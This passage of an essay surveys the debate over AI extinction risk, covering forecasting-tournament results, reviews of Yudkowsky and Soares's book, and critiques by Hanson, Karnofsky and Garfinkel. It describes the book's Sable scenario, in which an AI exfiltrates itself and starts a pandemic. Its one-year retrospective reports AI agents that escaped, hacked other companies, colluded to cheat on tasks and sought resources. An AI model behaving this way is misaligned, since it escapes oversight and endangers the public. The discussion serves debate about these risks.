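Pairs varied widely around these medians. The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Learning the answer would remove 23 percent of the disagreement for one pair and increase it for some others. Some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, because it would mean that the tests had caught the danger in time.

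### Why they still disagreed

One explanation is that the two groups had different expectations about how fast the world changes, so each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics tended to assume that change is slow, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

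The forecasts support this only in part. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070 was 43 percent, while the sceptics' was 2 percent. Even the highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. If this disagreement about growth were the root of the dispute, the groups' estimates of risk should converge when both assume that such growth happens, but the sceptics' median rises only to 0.5 percent, against 26 percent for the concerned group.

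Both groups also gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon capable AI would become powerful. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

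The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. One sceptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent. The label "sceptic" is misleading for people like these, and some of them objected to it.

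A second explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that the groups disagreed about how far to trust long arguments. The sceptics thought many things would all have to happen for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned participants thought many things would all have to happen for it to survive. A made-up example shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 25 percent chance, the risk is about 0.1 percent (0.25 to the fifth power), which is the sceptics' starting figure. If survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 95 percent chance, the risk is about 23 percent, close to the concerned group's figure. Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable at first glance.

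The same difference appears in what would change each group's forecast. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the concerned group's median would fall to 2 percent, while the sceptics' would not move. But a demonstration of dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten. The sceptics wanted to see something happen before they accepted a theory, whether it was reassuring or frightening.

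The third explanation is group loyalty. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own forecasts at all if those researchers halved their estimates. Group loyalty could explain these results, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind by someone whose judgement they trust as a sign of new evidence. Gus, for instance, would want to know why the researchers had changed their minds.

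Loyalty also doesn't explain why estimates varied so much within each group. The concerned participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent. The concerned group was also somewhat more open to outside opinion, since superforecasters' views would move it slightly, while alignment researchers' views would not move the median sceptic at all. The study cannot rule out social pressure, but it gives little reason to think it was the main cause.

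Failing to agree is not unusual, either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars often had new data to argue over, while the forecasters of 2023 mostly had each other's comments.

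### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
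| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median forecast for when AI would win the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI did it in July 2025.

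Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts' better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

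More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

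The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters' ratings had risen by 0.39 points in nine months, twice as much as the experts'. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that AI able to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert, who expects it in 2050.

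Even these forecasts quickly became dated. The survey asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record at the time was an hour and a half, and superforecasters and experts expected about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured three hours and six minutes.

### From capabilities to extinction

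The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants had been on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. The tournament therefore gives little support for the idea that people who were wrong about AI's abilities are also wrong about its dangers. Most earlier research on forecasting skill concerns questions that resolve within two years, so nobody knows whether any of these people can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2100.

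The two groups' answers in 2023 show why the inference is weak. One event in the table of cruxes has already happened. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the qualifying problems, in 2026, and Buterin cited the proof as a sign of rapid progress. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, and neither group expected it to change their view of extinction risk much. Another candidate crux was AI beating the median forecast of ten superforecasters. That is close, since Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The sceptics had said that if it happened, their median estimate of extinction risk would be 0.2 percent.

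The sceptics could hold these views consistently because they had never relied on AI staying weak. Their median estimate of the chance of very capable AI by 2100 was already 90 percent. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, a risk estimate of 0.12 percent would have risen to about 0.13 percent.

The timing matters more, because if such AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2090, it has several more decades to go wrong before the century ends. James, one of the sceptics, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because dangerous AI would take a long time to build, go astray and kill everyone. Anyone who reasons this way should now be more worried, since it looks likely to be built sooner than they expected. Sceptics who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone have much less reason to change their minds.

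Better measurements of AI's abilities have not ended the disagreement either. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI passed various milestones in automating AI research, and their answers still differed significantly. Experts on the institute's regular panel have raised their expectations of AI but remain far from MIRI's view of the danger. In mid-2026, they put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

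## How reviewers treated If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on 16 September 2025 and was on the *New York Times* best-seller lists by early October. It put the whole argument into about 250 pages, short enough for reviewers to read in full. In a sample of fourteen reviews, most critics disputed some part of the argument. A few instead mocked the book or its authors, in some of the largest publications.

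### The book and its demand

MIRI (2025) told its donors that its efforts that year had centred on the book. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI staff offered reading groups discussion questions, help running meetings and possibly free copies.

In the first of three parts, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals nobody chose and could destroy humanity. The second part is a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself from its developer, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. The virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then need AI to cure. Sable then becomes a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. In the last part, they argue that no existing plan would prevent such a disaster and demand a worldwide ban by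 treaty. Nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs used tens of thousands. Publishing research on more efficient AI techniques would be a crime, and countries would threaten to bomb data centers to enforce the treaty.

Each chapter opens with a parable and ends with a QR code linking to a website where MIRI staff answer common questions about that chapter and add material the authors thought inessential.

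### Fourteen reviews

Nine of the reviews appeared in general newspapers and magazines or in publications about science and technology. Stephen Marche reviewed the book for the *New York Times* nearly three weeks before it went on sale, together with *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of the 2023 warnings. Grace Byron reviewed it for the *Washington Post*, and the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* also ran her review, under the headline "Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?" Adam Becker, in the *Atlantic*, thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but found no scientific case in the book. Gareth Watkins reviewed it for the *New Statesman* under the headline "The guru of the AI apocalypse".

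Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* would rather people worked on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the proposed remedies were even less likely than extinction, and Ian Leslie of the *Observer* doubted that superintelligence was imminent or that it would probably end humanity. Two reviewers were persuaded enough to be frightened. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* wanted everyone who cares about the future to read the book, and Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, hoped it was wrong but could see no way out.

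The other five reviewers write about AI policy or are close to the AI-safety world. Besides Kraus in Lawfare, they are the reviewer for the AI newsletter Transformer, Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk, Kelsey Piper in The Argument, and Scott Alexander. According to Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), Alexander recommends the book to general readers, though he disagrees with some details and is much less certain of its main claim. Piper's review is The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

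The table uses the premise numbers from MIRI's statement of its case: AI will pass the human level soon (1), it will pursue goals (2), the goals will be wrong (3), it will have both a reason and the power to remove humanity (4), and only a worldwide halt can prevent this (5). The table relies on passages quoted in other publications for the nine newspapers and magazines, and on Collier's description for Alexander, so these reviews may contain more argument than it shows.

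| Reviewer and outlet | Verdict | What the reviewer disputes | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marche, *New York Times* | Hostile: "reads like a Scientology manual" | Nothing specific | Label |
| Byron, *Washington Post* | Mostly hostile: "less a manual than a polemic" | Nothing specific | Label |
| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Hostile: "not a serious book" | Nothing specific | Source-based |
| Becker, *Atlantic* | Hostile: "They are just wrong" | The evidence for the whole case | Premise-level, label |
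| Aron, *New Scientist* | "Extremely readable" but "fatally flawed" | The argument as a whole | Premise-level |
| Levy, *Wired* | Doubtful: "too bizarre to be true" | Premise 4, and whether a halt is achievable | Premise-level |
| Leslie, *Observer* | "A lot of fun" but unconvincing | Premise 1, and whether extinction would follow | Premise-level |
| Shariatmadari, *Guardian* | Favourable: "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" | Nothing | None |
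| Whipple, *The Times* | Favourable: compelling and disturbing | Nothing | None |
| Kraus, Lawfare | Respectful, but the thesis "remains unproven" | Premises 3 and 4 | Premise-level |
| Transformer | Accepts the warning, dislikes the "painful prose" | Premise 4, and the choice of remedies | Premise-level |
| Collier, Asterisk | Hostile: "a regression" | Premises 1 and 3 | Premise-level |
| Piper, The Argument | Mixed: "a very important book", badly argued | Premises 2, 3 and 5 | Premise-level |
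| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Favourable | How certain the conclusion is | Premise-level |

Nine of the fourteen reviews dispute the argument, three offer only a label or a reason to distrust the source, and two dispute nothing. Three of the nine are doubtful cases. Levy appeals to his gut, Aron does not name the flaw in the quoted verdict, and Becker complains about missing evidence but does not single out a premise in the quoted lines. A stricter reader could move all three to the second group, which would leave six reviews in each of the first two groups. Only one reader sorted the reviews, so there is no second opinion to compare.

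The sample of fourteen reviews leaves out favourable ones in the *Spectator*, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, *Kirkus Reviews*, *Booklist* and *Publishers Weekly*, whose reviewer called the book an "urgent clarion call". It deliberately includes five reviewers close to AI safety, all of whom dispute a premise. At most four of the nine others do. The sample therefore cannot show how the press as a whole treated the book, but it does show that critics who wanted to argue with the book were able to do so.

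None of the fourteen reviewers clearly attacks a position that Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold, which was a common mistake in the arguments of 2023. Perhaps this is because a short book with a blunt thesis is harder to misread than two decades of blog posts.

### Clara Collier's rejection

Collier calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligent AI. Her review is still among the harshest, and she attacks the book's argument in more detail than any other reviewer.

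Collier's main objection concerns fast takeoff, the idea that AI will quickly go from below human level to far above it. She writes that Yudkowsky and Soares give it two sentences in their introduction and never defend it, though much of the book depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Collier thinks having only one try is fatal only if the systems researchers can study beforehand are too different from a superintelligence to teach them anything. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, she expects more than one try. She adds that progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

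Yudkowsky saw an earlier version of the review and replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. He is partly right. However slowly AI improves, somebody will eventually switch on the first system able to defeat humanity, and no earlier test will have been quite like it. But if progress is gradual, the last system that engineers tested safely will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so they will have learned more from the tests. The danger remains, but near-certainty of catastrophe becomes much harder to defend. Kraus also could not see why the authors expect such a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

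Collier also objects that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In the book's second chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and they infer that the systems will have strange values. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand, because he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If that is still the reason, the details of modern training hardly matter. Collier thinks that if they do matter, Yudkowsky and Soares should also give readers the facts that point the other way. Today's systems learn from human writing, and when they have harmed people, their motives have been easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back and makes its owner money.

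The book's example of alien behaviour is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Collier points out that developers have since made such hostility extremely rare, and that the authors never mention this.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reach one conclusion by two routes, and an argument that still holds after a complete change of technology may just be general. But they cannot consistently use Sydney as evidence about superintelligence while holding that nobody can learn how to control one from research on current systems. If they answer that current systems reveal the problem but not the solution, they have to explain why we can learn so much less from successful fixes than from failures.

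Collier also notes that every objection the authors answer in chapter five, such as that AI might trade with humans or keep them as pets, was already around in 2008. She advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because she finds them consistent, though she disagrees with them. She complains that the book is a worse version of a case she knows well.

### Kelsey Piper's half-agreement

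Piper knows and likes Yudkowsky and has argued with him for years, but she declined to write a profile of him. She wrote of the book, "It's right about its core claims or it's wrong about them." She agrees with about half of the book.

Piper finds that the authors argue at length for three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something whose pursuit would destroy us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She finds that they also rely on two premises they barely defend. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

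Piper accepts the first premise and thinks her argument for it is better than the book's. The book compares humanity with an army of the 1800s facing a modern one. Piper compares humanity with her children, who are astonished when she sees glue on a five-year-old's hands and works out who spilled the superglue. A small child cannot deceive an attentive adult for long because the child does not know what will give the plan away. Adults planning to trap a superintelligence would be in the child's position, and Piper doubts that they would carry out a good plan even if they had one.

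After reading the book, she was still uncertain whether engineers could give an AI safe goals. Chatbots have threatened people and failed suicidal teenagers, but they also answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time. Nobody has shown whether aligning a superintelligence will be more like the failures or the arithmetic.

Piper thinks most intelligent critics disagree with the authors about whether a superintelligence would need long-term goals of its own. These critics imagine a much better ChatGPT, not a hostile machine that its builders would have to outwit. Piper guesses that the companies' current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but not in general, so she can accept the title's conditional claim and still bet that nobody will build a general superintelligence. She is also unconvinced that a laboratory might create superintelligence overnight by accident,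 which she calls the weakest part of the argument. Collier raises the same objection, though Piper's review is much friendlier.

Piper disputes much of the forecast but still supports a ban close to MIRI's, because she thinks a moderate chance of extinction is enough to justify one. She compares rushing ahead to sending a train with no brakes and all of humanity on board down a track that people are still laying. If she were a presidential candidate, her slogan would be "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs." She doubts whether governments will act before they have proof.

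### The Scientology line

Marche gives the book the clearest label in the sample. In the excerpt from his article on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, he likens the book to a Scientology manual because of its "weird, unhelpful parables" and its QR codes, and says reading it is like being locked in a room with annoying college students while they try mushrooms. These are reasons to dislike the book, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The Scientology comparison also suggests a secretive sect, but the QR codes lead to free web pages, and MIRI's separate statement of its case had been online since February. MIRI researchers reposted that statement in August, explaining that they expected it to stay useful because the book "is long and costs money".

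Marche's line spread more widely than most of the arguments. Piper repeats it in a footnote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, treated it and the physicist Max Tegmark's "the most important book of the decade" as opposite extremes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus puts the truth somewhere in between and advises, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In the *Times Literary Supplement*, he called the book deeply flawed but thought the authors had presented their thesis thoughtfully.

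In the *New Statesman*, Watkins criticised Yudkowsky himself, writing that his legacy was to make the world "cheaper, sillier, and more Online". If that is true, it might be a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's taste or his influence on the people around him, but it would take a further argument to show that he is wrong about AI.

Byron's review is harder to classify. She mocked the authors as "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored", but in the same sentence she called them experts in their field. In the longer passage printed in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), she lists reasons for opposing AI that the authors ignore, including job loss, environmental damage and racism. This resembles the complaint that AI ethics researchers made in 2023, but Byron is asking for additional reasons to oppose AI, and a book about extinction can be right without including them.

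Becker explicitly rejected one reason for dismissing the book because of its source, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares "are not grifters", unlike many others who make loud predictions about AI. The *Atlantic* still ran his article as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". His charge of "shaky analogies" has some merit, because someone can always find another analogy that supports the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to the safety of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer networks, and argue that superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. In a review, Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descend from explosives, while superintelligence would descend from fairly harmless chat assistants.

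### Whether hostile reviewers engaged less

A reviewer's tone is a poor guide to how closely they engaged with the book's argument. Collier's verdict is as severe as Becker's, yet her argument is the most thorough of the fourteen. Shariatmadari and Whipple, the two reviewers who were most impressed, dispute nothing, though they may have weighed the argument and accepted it.

How well a reviewer knew the subject seems to matter more. The five who write about AI policy or move in AI-safety circles all questioned a specific step in the book's argument, and several had followed the debate for years. The mockery came from generalists with the largest audiences, which gives the community's complaint some support. But the generalists had less room, and Marche had to cover two books in one article. A newspaper critic who also reviews novels cannot be expected to know about fast takeoff, especially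 when the book barely mentions it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also harsh toward its opponents, comparing optimistic safety researchers to alchemists and denying that they sound like engineers who "respect the problem". Collier takes the subtext to be that these researchers are idiots. She replies that the two sides disagree about how AI will progress, not about how seriously to take the danger, and adds in a footnote that real alchemists wrote something more like lab notes. Transformer's reviewer called the same passage "particularly incisive".

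### The parables and the title

Both sympathetic and hostile reviewers complained about the book's form. Piper found the parables exasperating, and Byron wrote that some read "like gibberish". Transformer's reviewer thought the parables often made their point but were needlessly self-referential, and called the writing "unbearably smug". Two of these three critics take the danger seriously, so Marche's irritation was probably not just an excuse to avoid the subject.

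Other reviewers liked these features. Whipple said parts of the book resembled a thriller. Huntington (2026), a doctor writing in the journal *Family Medicine*, found that "the tone is not shrill" and described the QR codes as a service to readers who wanted more after a chapter.

The more serious problem was that the book left parts of its argument to the website. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum had looked forward to a detailed account of how modern AI works and why present safety efforts are likely to fail, but did not get one (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, February 2026). Piper checked the online notes whenever a step seemed to be missing and usually found it there, but she expects very few readers to do the same.

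The Transformer reviewer asked why, if a superior species has no use for its inferiors, humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied under the review that the book's website answers the same question about horses, and that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. This is a good answer, because the harm to primates comes mostly from indifference, as the book's argument would predict. But it was not in the book, and a reviewer is entitled to judge the book. The reader also asked whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the arguments or only with the style, overlooking that the question about monkeys was a disagreement with one of the arguments.

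Headline writers dropped the condition in the book's title, "If anyone builds it". *The Times* ran Whipple's review as "AI — it's going to kill us all", and *New Scientist* ran Aron's as "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". The change is less unfair than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments prevent it. The second half of the title allows no exceptions, so reviewers asked whether the book had proved that disaster was certain. Kraus and Piper both concluded that it had not, though both still thought the danger serious. They might have objected less to a book called *Superintelligence Could Kill Everyone*, but that title would have misstated what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

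### One year later

For the book's first anniversary, in September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Their review of the year mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January, but most of it is about AI itself. By their account, AI agents at OpenAI escaped in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incident was much worse than the company's first announcements implied.

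The agents in these events sought resources in order to complete their tasks, as premise 4's account of motive predicts. Transformer's reviewer had wanted more evidence of this kind. The events also count against the hope that AI would only answer questions. But the agents did not defeat anyone, and wanting to cheat on a task is not a very alien motive, so Collier's doubts about strange values remain.

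Events in 2026 support Kraus's criticism of the Sable story about as much as they weaken it. He had found it implausible that a rogue AI could carry out cyberattacks and start a plague without anyone suspecting a machine. In 2026 people did find out within about three months, but they found out late and gradually, which is closer to the book's argument that companies and governments respond badly to shocks.

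At least one reader came to feel the risk because of events rather than the book. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, another post on the effective altruism forum, was written by someone who found Yudkowsky's warnings intellectually convincing in 2022 but not quite real, later came to prefer more moderate views, and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. Like the sceptical forecasters of 2023, this reader gave more weight to an actual event than to a theory about the future.

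People close to AI safety have continued to circulate criticism of the book. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for one of its videos. The page links to the book authors' own material, then to critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and William MacAskill and to the essay in which Barnett and colleagues call predictions like the book's unfalsifiable.

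Reception outside those circles is still uneven. The news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and announced a sceptical reply by the technology critic Paris Marx for the following day, so its readers could compare the two. Marx has called doomsday scenarios a "science fictional storyline" meant to make AI companies' products look powerful and their ordinary harms look small. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at one of Marx's book talks why campaigners against data centers and campaigners against extinction have so little to do with each other, which made the audience laugh.

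Marx's theory fits Soares badly, though it may fit some executives. Soares wants governments to stop the companies whose products he would be advertising under that theory. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has also stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

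## The criticism that the case rests on theory instead of evidence

Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but object to the way MIRI reasons about it. They think its researchers put far too much trust in long abstract arguments that have not been checked against experience. People close to the community have raised this objection since 2008, often after years of reading and debate, so it is hard to dismiss as a refusal to listen.

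### Robin Hanson's advice, 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated live in June 2011, and MIRI later collected the exchange in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky's usual scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team of programmers would add a few deep insights to the published research and write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code. The AI would then improve itself until nobody could stop it, without needing much computing power. His reasons included that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a small difference in brain design seemed to separate humans from chimpanzees.

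Hanson thought this underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. He also criticised the method in a post, *Test Near, Apply Far*. According to MinibearRex's (2012) summary, he argued that people should avoid inventing abstractions that apply only to remote things, and should make sure that the ones they use work on more familiar cases. By that standard, a theory of how AI will improve itself should first explain something people can already observe, such as how quickly companies improve their own tools.

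Hanson was right about computing power and data, which have been central to AI's progress since. But he also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. The debate was checkable enough that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* could set out to score both men on the claims tested over the next 15 years or so.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later. His argument is sensible if that knowledge comes well before the danger, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

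### Holden Karnofsky's criticism and change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, whose later essays the sceptical forecasters read in 2023, was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors.

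The institute hoped to work out in advance how to give a superintelligence goals that humans could live with. Karnofsky imagined a case in which the institute believed it had succeeded, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked its reasoning before anyone switched the machine on. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see what happens and adjust, and that the institute would be placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

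This objection counts against the institute's remedy, but if anything it makes the danger look worse. A distinction between tools and agents reassured Karnofsky. Google Maps, a tool, compares routes and displays the best one, and the traveller decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same comparison and then act on the result. Karnofsky expected that programmers could leave out that last step even in very advanced systems. Such a machine could give superhuman advice without wanting anything, so it would have no reason to deceive people. He found almost nothing in the institute's public writing about why AI would have to be an agent.

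The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Yudkowsky began his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by thanking Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique. If such critiques were rare in 2012, the community had some reason to feel ignored.

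Early chatbots, which only answered questions, were close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Companies then gave the same kind of model access to the internet and other software and let it act. Some people had warned Karnofsky that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance about the danger from such developers.

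Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had come to advocate work on AI risk. He had once assumed that most experts had good reasons not to worry and had not bothered to explain them. After getting to know AI researchers and seeing how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he decided that no field had the relevant expertise. In studying the history of philanthropy, he had also found many people who seemed to have shown remarkable foresight mainly by reasoning. He now thought that a simple argument with no clear flaws deserved serious attention until someone found one, even if people disliked its conclusion.

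Little of this was new evidence about AI itself. Karnofsky's main change was to his standard for taking an untested argument seriously, and he was not certain he had been right to change it. He still thought much of the effective altruism movement gave too little weight to feedback. Someone who kept his earlier standard could read the same material and remain a sceptic. But his change of mind had large consequences, because it helped lead Open Philanthropy to start funding the field.

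### Ben Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 alarmed many readers, although it contained no important new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took this as a sign that people were deferring to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he asked whether Yudkowsky's record justified that much trust, and gave these examples:

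| When | What Yudkowsky believed | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few insights and little computing power would produce a sudden leap in AI | Wrong about computing power |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50 percent | Unresolved, but many researchers have dropped the sudden leap on which the early arguments relied |
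| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice gave strong support to the case for AI risk | Disputed |

Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and admitted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the oldest forecast. He included that forecast because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one: both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

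Some readers objected that Garfinkel had attacked Yudkowsky's credibility instead of his arguments, which Yudkowsky had published at length. The post does focus on Yudkowsky's credibility, but Garfinkel was answering people who believed in doom largely because Yudkowsky did, and for them Yudkowsky's record is directly relevant. Garfinkel had also addressed the arguments elsewhere, for example in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

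A safety researcher made a better objection in the comments, writing that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make bold claims have no failures for a critic to list. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and keep learning from his ideas. Another commenter replied that the exact probabilities can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth if AI posed no such risk, because humanity survives AI in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

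Reflecting later on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and said he might drop the example about rational choice. He still saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not always the best judge of it, since they may have been early because they are too easily convinced.

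Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to distrust his near-certainty, but it has much less bearing on the premises. Nobody can read a trained system's goals from its numbers, and his 1999 views on nanotechnology don't change that. The 2008 mistake matters more, because the early case for AI risk relied on a small project making a sudden leap. When an assumption like that is dropped and the conclusion stays the same, critics may fairly ask what now supports the conclusion, as Collier did in reviewing the book.

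### Two critiques from 2025

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, so they have a stake in AI development continuing. In a November 2025 essay, they tried to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but found little evidence in it to address. The book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems.

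Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that an evil superintelligence already exists, but they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems. Without one, they argue, Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any good behaviour as an act. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, and many possible motives for sharing food are unkind, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

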